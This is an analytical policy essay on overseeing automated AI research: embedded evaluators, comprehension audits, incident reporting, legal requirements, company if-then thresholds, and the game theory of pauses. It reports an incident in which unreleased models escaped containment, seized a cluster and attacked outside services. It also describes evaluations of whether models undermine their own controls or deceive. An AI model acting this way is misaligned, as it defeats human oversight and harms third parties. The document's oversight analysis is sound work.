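Companies can publish indicators without waiting for a law, and they can change what they publish as researchers learn what matters. IFP points out that companies used to be more open. In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail, and in 2022 Google published how a model's abilities depended on its design, data and computing power. IFP wants employees of frontier developers to press their managers to return to this level of openness.

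OpenAI and Anthropic have published a lot about their use of AI in research, but they decide what to include. An outsider who sees more may reach a different conclusion. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But after reading a private version of the report and other internal data, they thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

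Companies can also volunteer for an outside assessment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the risk of misalignment in AI agents working inside the companies. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The assessment covered the models the companies had between 16 February and 16 March, so METR could study ones that were not yet on sale. But a company that expected an embarrassing result could decline to take part.

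### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company but for an independent organisation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

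METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information, but METR can then disclose that Anthropic required this and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

The right to disclose redactions is very important. Suppose an evaluator finds ten pieces of evidence and the company removes the three most worrying. Readers might assume that the other seven were the whole case unless the evaluator can tell them that something important is missing, even if it can't say what. In its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

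On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The four organisations each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

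Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for a team of six to spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will examine whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal deployment, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. These questions are relevant to automated research because a model that helps build its successor has an opportunity to tamper with it.

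OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but says the programme falls short of the pledge. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Apollo had negotiated the right to explain its working conditions publicly, so readers won't mistake a lack of access for a clean result.

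Findings from short projects also go out of date quickly. At the recent pace, time horizons could more than double during a four-month project, so by the end the company may be using models much more capable than those the evaluators first examined. A permanent team could keep up, but these arrangements are voluntary, and the company can decide not to continue them.

### Comprehension audits

Embedded evaluators mostly examine models and the controls around them. Bodkin and colleagues propose also testing whether the people responsible for AI-assisted research understand it. Their comprehension audits resemble the oral examination for a doctorate:

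1. Auditors with expert knowledge learn how the company works and get access to its code, plans and training materials.
2. They choose a piece of research, such as a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. They choose some pieces at random and others because of warning signs, such as a drop in human review.
3. They study the work without telling the people responsible for it, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
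4. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the people responsible explain the work. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or produce answers.
5. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and write a report.

The team needs to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions. It also needs to be familiar with the results and how it analysed them. Nobody has to explain a model's behaviour beyond what experts in the field already know. One person doesn't have to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer each important question.

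Suppose a team lets agents run hundreds of experiments and then adopts the training method with the best score. The auditors might ask what data the agents used, which alternatives failed, and when the new method might stop working. A team that could only say the score went up would probably fail. Learning the answers just before the audit wouldn't help much, because the auditors look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it.

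After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team has filled the gap in its understanding and the auditors have confirmed this. If failures recur or affect a critical system, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place in the meantime. Individual employees face no punishment, which should make them more willing to admit what they don't know.

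A company wouldn't have to audit everything. If a fraction f of its work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding, but could easily miss a single dangerous change that nobody understands.

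One objection is that AI may become better than people at reviewing AI's work, and the audits would then slow research for no benefit. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate, and that people should stay involved until someone does. This is a reasonable default, but it could slow research greatly, because research could go no faster than people could learn its results.

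No frontier developer has tried the audits yet, and the grading rules will probably need a lot of work. A team can also understand a change perfectly and still misjudge whether it is safe. Bodkin and colleagues describe the audits as an early warning and a brake, not a way to make automated research safe.

### Incident reporting

According to IFP, in July 2026 copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed environment inside the company, took over a computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face. A regulator can learn things from an incident like this that tests may not reveal, because it happens in real working conditions. If companies had to report such incidents quickly, others could check their own systems for the same weakness.

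Neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had proposed that companies report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". If "deployed" means available to customers, that proposal might not have covered the incident either. A better rule would apply to any model the company uses or tests, even if it is never sold.

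Two bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and require them to state whether it involved internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act explicitly covers models that a company uses only internally, and would require a report if such a model showed, "when unprompted", that it could substantially speed up or automate AI research. The government would then learn of a dangerous ability before it had caused any harm.

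### Whistleblower protection

Formal reports are of little use if a company hides an incident or decides it doesn't count. An employee may then be the only person who can tell outsiders. California's SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or violate the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report security weaknesses, illegal conduct or dangers to the public.

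Legal protection for whistleblowers only helps if someone notices the problem, and automation could make this less likely. When ten researchers understand a project, any of them might object to it, but if one manager directs a thousand agents, there may be nobody else to speak up. Whistleblower laws are therefore most useful while people still do a good part of the work, and other kinds of monitoring become more important later.

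### Government staff inside companies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models before release under voluntary agreements with American companies. IFP wants CAISI to place staff inside frontier developers, where they could learn about major research projects and internal deployments as they happen. IFP would also give CAISI a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet, because in a fast-moving situation a warning from these staff would be of little use if it took two months to reach anyone with authority.

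OpenAI's proposal would make CAISI a permanent institution with legal powers, more competitive pay and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, companies would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. A company would prefer this to a regulator with a veto. The deadline creates a risk that dangerous models would be released because an understaffed CAISI ran out of time.

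OpenAI recognises that evaluations before public release would still miss models that never leave the company. It therefore also proposes regular assessments by organisations that CAISI has certified. These would cover internal deployments, security, and progress toward recursive self-improvement, and developers would share their own measurements of that progress with CAISI. The proposal deals directly with the problem, but someone still has to work out how to measure the progress, which OpenAI wants CAISI to treat as an urgent priority.

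None of this would show the American government what companies in other countries are doing. Toner and colleagues suggest that it consider using its intelligence agencies to find out, especially where those companies don't take part in voluntary disclosure.

### What the law requires

Existing laws mostly require companies to describe how they manage risk. SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to publish a safety framework that covers internal models.

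The European Union has a binding AI Act and a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI that companies can choose to sign. The Act requires some disclosure about the computing power used in training. But Toner and colleagues warn that the Act may not apply to internal deployment outside the EU, and the leading American companies could do most of their automated research in the United States.

| Measure | Status | What it covers |
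|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Law | Published plans for managing risk, including from internal use; whistleblower protection |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Law | Published safety frameworks that apply to internal models |
| EU Code of Practice | In place; companies choose whether to sign | Some transparency about frontier AI, but little about research automation |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Bill introduced in July 2026 | How a developer decides on internal deployment; confidential risk reports; incidents within 72 hours |
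| AI Incident Reporting Act (US) | Bill introduced in June 2026 | Reports on models that a company uses only internally |

Both federal bills were still pending when IFP reviewed them in August 2026. OpenAI wants Congress to build on the state laws and then override state rules on the same risks. This would spare companies from following several sets of rules, but a weak federal law could remove existing state protections.

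The two state laws mention internal deployment, but a company could comply with both without disclosing how much of its research is done by AI, how often people review that work, or how far its best internal model is ahead of its public ones. The FRONTIER Act would help by requiring regular confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use. But officials would also need the underlying measurements to check whether the company's assessment was reasonable.

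### Lawyers and trade secrets

A legal duty to disclose could plausibly discourage informal sharing, a worry raised at the Georgetown workshop. That worry is based on experience, and nobody has measured the effect.

A law can reduce the conflict by requiring only a few things. IFP would require companies to disclose their risk management, incidents, and the documents that set out how their models should behave, but would leave reporting on most indicators of automation voluntary, so informal conversations about them could continue. But governments might still lack the figures that would show research speeding up. Toner and colleagues mention the Defense Production Act, an existing American law, as one way to require companies to share information privately if voluntary methods fail.

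Trade secrets are a more concrete worry. Detailed figures on computing power could reveal a company's strategy, and a description of what is holding its research back could help a rival solve the same problem. Such disclosures could also speed up the race that monitoring is supposed to make safer. IFP replies that the leading American and Chinese companies probably already know most of the general technical facts. It also argues that the public's interest in automated research outweighs some commercial harm, though it makes an exception for important breakthroughs that foreign companies don't yet have.

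Companies could give detailed figures to the government and only general ones to the public. Chan and colleagues also suggest publishing figures for the whole industry instead of for each company, but this works poorly when there are few companies. Suppose the published figure shows that AI designs an average of 40% of experiments at two developers. A developer whose own figure is 30% can work out that its rival's is 50%. With more companies, the average protects their secrets better, but it could also hide a company that had stopped checking its AI's work.

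## Thresholds that trigger action

Good measurements of automated research make little difference if nobody has to act on them. Several frontier developers have therefore made if-then commitments, which are promises to take specific action if their AI reaches a certain level. A riverside town does the same when it decides, in dry weather, to close its flood gates once the water reaches four metres.

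An if-then commitment needs a threshold fixed in advance, a test of whether AI has reached it, and an action that must follow if it has. People who disagree about the future can still agree to such a commitment, because someone who thinks AI will never reach the threshold gives up little by promising to act if it does. Deciding early also helps, because a company about to launch a valuable model has a strong incentive to conclude that the risk is acceptable.

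Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* explains that the safeguards came in levels inspired by laboratory biosafety levels. The lowest level covered systems as basic as a chess program. An earlier version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the next threshold or the safeguards for that threshold were already in place.

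### Where the companies draw the line

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated AI research. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at least twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI, and twice as fast as in its best stretch of at least three model generations before AI helped much.
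- AI research automation is plausibly a substantial cause, so that progress seems likely to speed up even more.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 each set a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | What AI can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
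| OpenAI, Critical | Does research better than people, or delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Security against more capable attackers, and a review of the safety case |

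A company whose progress had doubled in speed would meet Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold. OpenAI's higher threshold is also the only one that explicitly requires a halt.

### What Anthropic has to do

Anthropic can keep developing AI after crossing its threshold. It plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, and have AI search the logs for problems. It also plans to test its models for dangerous behaviour and publish the results with at least one outside review. If it cuts so much from a public risk report that readers can't judge the conclusions, it must show an outside reviewer a nearly complete version. The reviewer can then publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

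The policy also describes what every frontier developer should be able to show at this point, for instance that even hackers backed by a powerful state can't steal its models and that even its chief executive can't use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends these standards for the whole industry but doesn't promise to meet them if other developers don't. It does promise that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case for safety.

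Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one company paused while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

That is a serious argument, and it resembles Steel's objection to self-defeating precautions. But it leaves the commitment weakest in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

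### Sixteen people and one question

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Claude was already doing too well on most of the company's tests for the results to rule anything out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines that survey in detail.

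The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% gave the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%.

Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but following up only the worrying answers can only shift the result toward finding that the model did not meet the threshold. One of the five never directly answered the question, and in its original review METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

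The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title named the stricter safety level that a high answer would trigger, and the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample, and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

The sample would have been too small even with perfect questions. If 16 randomly chosen people all say no, up to 17% of their colleagues could still say yes, at the usual 95% confidence level.

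METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had tested for the wrong thing. If AI ran every experiment and wrote all the code while people chose the research direction, research wouldn't be fully automated, but progress could still speed up enormously.

Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, but METR agreed with its conclusion that the risk was very low. Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research, and METR's own tests also suggested that the risk was very low. METR sent Anthropic its finished reviews on 27 April. They didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, which was by then Anthropic's most capable model.

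### An estimate of 1.97

In August, Anthropic published a second report, covering February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, the company again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

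The private estimate was just below two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, which partly explains the public wording.

No method of measuring research speed can distinguish a speed-up factor of 2 from the 1.97 that METR calculated from one of the company's indicators. If the standard error were 0.3, a measurement of 1.97 would leave about a 46% chance that the true factor was above 2. The public statement that the speed-up was less than a factor of 2 was accurate as a central estimate, but it sounded like an established result when it was only slightly more likely than not to be true.

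In November, METR concluded that the July models posed little catastrophic risk and that they might already have crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is based on the speed of research, and fast research can still produce models that are safe to use. The threshold is meant to prompt people to prepare while the risk is still low.

Above the threshold of two, outside review of a heavily redacted report is compulsory. Below it, review is optional unless Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for it. The trust had not asked when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, which recommends that it do so next time. Anthropic gave METR access anyway, but a less cooperative company could have used the figure of 1.97 as a reason to refuse.

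### The threshold is met

On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic explained that the decision reflected its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not its observations of current models.

In a document published a day earlier, Anthropic said it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

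Anthropic also had not crossed the threshold in the other way, by building AI that could replace its researchers. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR made that judgement in September, before finishing its more thorough investigation of the company.

Almost four months passed between 15 July, the date of the models that METR thinks may have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's announcement.

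### Twice as fast as what?

The wording of the threshold leaves room for honest disagreement, including about which baseline to use. Suppose a company's score on a capability index used to rise by 10 points a year on average, and by 14 a year in its best long stretch. If the score now rises by 22 points a year, progress is more than twice as fast as the old average but only about 1.6 times as fast as in the best stretch. Anthropic's policy also requires a doubling of the best extended rate, so this company wouldn't have crossed the threshold.

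Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, used 2018 to 2024 as the baseline. METR's separate estimate of Anthropic's acceleration used March 2024 to October 2025. That period included a slow stretch, which could make the later speed-up look too large, but AI was already helping researchers by 2025, which could make it look too small. If that help made the baseline 10% faster than unaided research, progress measured at 1.9 times the baseline would be about 2.1 times the unaided rate. So a modest correction can move a company across the threshold in either direction.

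Another difficulty is that the policy and the August report use different tests. The policy requires only that overall progress has doubled and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The report compares the speed of Anthropic's research with what it would have been without AI. If AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7, as Lifland and colleagues calculate, the increase on that comparison was less than double. A company could therefore truthfully say that AI had not doubled its speed and still have crossed the policy's threshold.

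People can also easily confuse more output with faster progress. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that readers had found the February wording ambiguous, because it could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. The company clarified that it meant the pace of progress, which is much harder to double.

The policy gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold. Researchers who were twice as productive would fall far short of that. The fourfold gain that staff reported in March was therefore compatible with nobody having crossed the threshold.

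### Four minimum safeguards

A company doesn't need to settle whether the speed-up is 1.9 or 2.1 before taking some basic precautions. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, propose four for any developer whose AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development:

1. People at the company should thoroughly understand the details of how it trains and tests its systems that matter for safety, even when AI does the work.
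2. The company should be able to detect AI agents seriously misusing its computing power, for example by starting a training run that nobody authorised.
3. It should quickly tell its government about any potentially catastrophic risk that comes from automated research.
4. Its security should be good enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing its most important software once rapid, autonomous improvement to dangerous capabilities becomes possible.

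Anthropic's plan to log all critical development work would help with the second of these, and the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would test the first. The list's weakness is its trigger, because "significantly" is even vaguer than "twice as fast". But precision matters less when acting too early costs little. A company that starts watching for unauthorised training runs a year before it needs to would waste some money but probably learn something about its own systems.

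### Companies that judge themselves

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report. He may well be right about them, but it is awkward for any company's executives to decide whether the company has become dangerous while it is trying to sell shares.

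As internal checks, Anthropic shows each complete risk report to at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. It also requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, because a company's executives have an obvious interest in believing that argument.

Outside reviewers have also become more independent. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. By November, METR had much better access and publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models might have crossed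 the threshold.

Outside reviewers can expose a disagreement like this but can't settle it, because Anthropic doesn't have to accept their conclusion. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers, decide which of them must make a case for safety, and judge whether each case is good enough. This would solve the problem of companies judging themselves, as long as the third parties could see the evidence and didn't depend on the companies for income. It would also put careful and careless companies under the same rules, which no company can do by itself.

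### Moving the line

Companies can also rewrite a threshold as they get close to it. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Some of these changes were improvements. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for automated research in two, separating AI capable of all entry-level research from AI that dramatically sped up progress. The April 2026 clarification made the threshold harder to misread. If companies could never change their rules, they would have had to keep the mistakes they made in 2023, when nobody had much experience writing such rules.

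When a company loosens a threshold, it can be hard to tell whether it is correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment. Anthropic publishes its changes, usually with reasons, so outsiders can at least judge them. A stronger safeguard would be to apply any looser rule only to models that the company has not yet started training. The company could then still correct mistakes, but it couldn't loosen a rule to clear a model that had just failed a test.

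A company can also act before it is sure that a model has crossed a threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and needed more subjective judgements than it would like. Instead of relying only on those judgements, it published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, as it had already promised to do for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This is a sensible way to handle an unclear threshold, at least when the company only has to write a report.

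### Finding out too late

A test of research speed may not confirm that a company has crossed the threshold until months later, because it takes several models to tell a lasting acceleration from one good release. Forecasts may not give much warning either. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic's policy partly deals with this by counting a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed. The company's November announcement relied on that provision. But expectations are easier to argue about than measurements, and a company that doesn't want to cross the threshold can lower its forecast.

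Another solution is a buffer, a warning line set well below the level that worries people. With the same standard error of 0.3, a company that wanted to be 95% sure its true speed-up was below 2 would have to act once it measured about 1.5. Anthropic's private estimate in August would have been far over that line. Even its public figure had reached at least 1.5 by late September, according to Mowshowitz.

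Buffers cause false alarms. If the true speed-up were only 1.3, a measurement would come out above 1.5 about a quarter of the time. That error rate would be tolerable if the alarm led to an outside review, but very disruptive if it stopped all development. So it makes sense to attach light duties to a low threshold and demanding ones to a high threshold. Anthropic suggests in its policy that adding earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible, but it hasn't yet set any for automated research.

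A buffer also leaves less time to respond as research speeds up. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in the scale of its models. At the policy's example rate of a ninefold gain a year, a sixfold gain takes almost ten months. If progress doubles in speed, it takes less than five. The time would shrink this way even if the buffer were measured perfectly. In October 2024, though, the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that existing methods couldn't predict one with confidence.

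## Pacing, pauses and bans

A company can cross its own threshold, believe the danger is real and still carry on because it expects its rivals to do the same. People often call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had stopped. At the FAR.AI event in October 2026, some people used that description and others rejected it. Conitzer analysed a small game to see who was right, and found that the answer depends on how dangerous the research is and whether a second project adds to the danger.

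### Two players and a dangerous technology

Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gets a benefit of 1, and the other player gets nothing from it. Starting also does expected damage r to both players, so if r is 0.5, each loses half of what the starter gains. The table shows what one player ends up with.

| | If the risks add up | If a second project adds no risk |
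|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Only this player starts | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| Only the other player starts | −r | −r |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the risks add up. If the other player starts, this player gets 1 − 2r by starting and −r by holding back. If the other player holds back, this player gets 1 − r by starting and 0 by holding back. Either way, starting changes this player's payoff by 1 − r. So each player starts if r is below 1 and holds back if r is above 1, whatever the other does.

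But when both start, each gets 1 − 2r, which is less than 0 if r is above ½. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between ½ and 1. If r is ¾, both players start and each loses ½, although each would have got 0 if neither had started. If r is ¼, both start and each gains ½. If r is 3/2, a player who starts alone loses ½, so even a completely selfish player who understood the danger would not start.

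The right policy depends on r. When r is below ½, the players have no reason to want an agreement. When r is between ½ and 1, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and do want one, but promises aren't enough, because a player who is certain that the other will stop still gains 1 − r by cheating. If r is ¾, that gain is ¼, so the penalty needed to deter cheating is more than ¼ if inspectors catch every cheat and more than ½ if they catch only half. When r is above 1, the players need good information about the danger more than they need a treaty.

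However, r includes only the damage the player itself suffers. A company might have an r of 0.2 because its shareholders can lose only what they invested, while the damage to everyone else is a hundred times as large. Making the company liable for some of that damage would raise its r, perhaps above 1.

### Candles in a flammable house

Adding the projects' risks together makes sense if each project could go wrong in its own way. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, where either every such project ends in disaster or none does, so a second project adds no risk.

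Now if one player starts, the other gets −r by holding back and 1 − r by starting too. Starting is better by 1 however large r is, because the danger exists anyway. If the other player holds back, starting gives 1 − r, which is worse than the 0 from holding back when r is above 1. So when r is above 1, each player wants to do whatever the other does, and there are two stable outcomes, one where both hold back and one where both start. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If r is 3/2, both players get 0 if they hold back together and lose ½ if they start together, but a player who holds back alone loses 3/2. When r is below 1, both players start and both are better off.

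Conitzer illustrates the stag hunt with two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the house is flammable, one candle will burn the whole house down. Someone living there alone would never light one. But if the neighbour is lighting candles anyway, giving them up doesn't save the house. Conitzer suggests people could get into this absurd position gradually, by lighting tiny candles for years and then carrying on out of habit when the shops sell only big ones. AI developers have similarly spent years racing with less dangerous methods, so everyone expects them to keep racing.

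Each neighbour can have reason to stop without being certain that the other will. If a neighbour thinks the other will stop with probability q, stopping gives it −r(1 − q) on average, while starting gives it 1 − r whatever the other does. Stopping is better if q is above 1/r. With r at 3/2, a neighbour has to be about 67% confident that the other will stop. With r at 10, 10% is enough. So the more dangerous both neighbours believe the technology is, the less confident each has to be that the other will stop. Verification could also work here without any penalty, because neither neighbour wants to start if it believes the other has stopped.

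Conitzer thinks the truth is probably between the two extremes. If a second project adds half as much risk as the first, companies face a prisoner's dilemma when r is between ⅔ and 1, a stag hunt when it is between 1 and 2, and a technology that nobody should start developing when it is above 2. People who disagree about whether companies face a prisoner's dilemma may just be assuming different values of r.

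Real players will disagree about r too. If one puts it at ¼ and the other at 3/2, the first starts whatever the second does, and reassurance won't change that. Conitzer also worries that the house analogy makes the risks sound better understood than they are, since nobody can inspect AI the way they could inspect a house's walls.

### If the winner takes everything

In September 2026, President Donald Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In Conitzer's game, that premise makes an agreement more attractive, though people usually treat it as a reason not to slow down.

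Suppose one player's success lowers the other player's payoff by 1, instead of leaving it unchanged. If both start, the benefits cancel and only the damage is left, so each gets −2r if the risks add up and −r if they don't. Both would then prefer that neither started, however small r is. The temptation to cheat is unchanged, so the agreement would still need enforcement, but the players have more to gain from it.

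This reasoning assumes evenly matched players. A country sure of winning expects to gain 1 and lose nothing to its rival, so it has much less reason to negotiate. Trump also said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot".

### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

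The signers asked for the ability to slow AI development without asking for a slowdown itself. Someone who thinks the danger is still years away could sign to have that option later, because the tools may take years to build. Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan responded with the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would help NIST, the government's standards agency, track how well AI can improve itself.

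IFP notes that the letter relies on three undefended claims, namely that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that building the option to pace it is a good response. IFP finds some empirical support for the first claim. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will arrive by 2028, and METR projects in a simple forecast that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The other two claims rest more on qualitative arguments. The large number of signatures does show that the worry is common among people close to the work, which counts against the idea that outsiders invented it.

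### Moving the chips elsewhere

Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of automated AI research without stopping it. IFP objects that the word could cover almost any policy and proposes a more exact version. It would involve specifying which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, setting thresholds for them, and giving developers that cross a threshold incentives to move people and computing power into other work. This work could include running existing models for more customers, building applications such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, or doing research that makes AI safer or society more resilient.

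Suppose a developer is making discoveries at twice its old rate and then moves half of its experimental computing power to serving customers. In the Cobb–Douglas model used earlier, with labour and experiments weighted equally, its discovery rate falls by a factor of √2, to about 1.4 times the old rate. If its AI researchers also lose half their chips, so that half as many can work at once, the discovery rate returns to the old rate. This fits IFP's expectation that a paced version of automated research could still be much faster than today's research. The aim of pacing is to avoid a jump as big as Claude Mythos every week or every day.

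IFP hopes people who disagree about the future can agree on these thresholds, as they can on the ones companies set for themselves. A common threshold would bind careless developers as well as careful ones. Conitzer notes that, unlike in the game, nobody presses a button to start recursive self-improvement, but people could make starting it a clear decision by defining a red line.

The plan's weak part is its list of approved work. An automated reviewer that finds bugs in training code makes research both safer and faster. A company that wanted to keep its pace could classify much of its ordinary work as safety research, and outsiders would find this hard to dispute. IFP leaves open which activities pacing should cover and whether the government should influence where the resources go.

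### Offers to stop if others do

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way everyone could verify. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he is "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries do too. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing. Both executives' remarks appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

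Players in a stag hunt would sincerely make this kind of offer, but so could players who had no intention of stopping. As long as nobody can verify a pause, the condition is never met and the offer doesn't oblige anyone to stop. "Expect" is also weaker than "promise". Spending money and staff time on making verification possible would be better evidence of sincerity, and Anthropic says it will do this.

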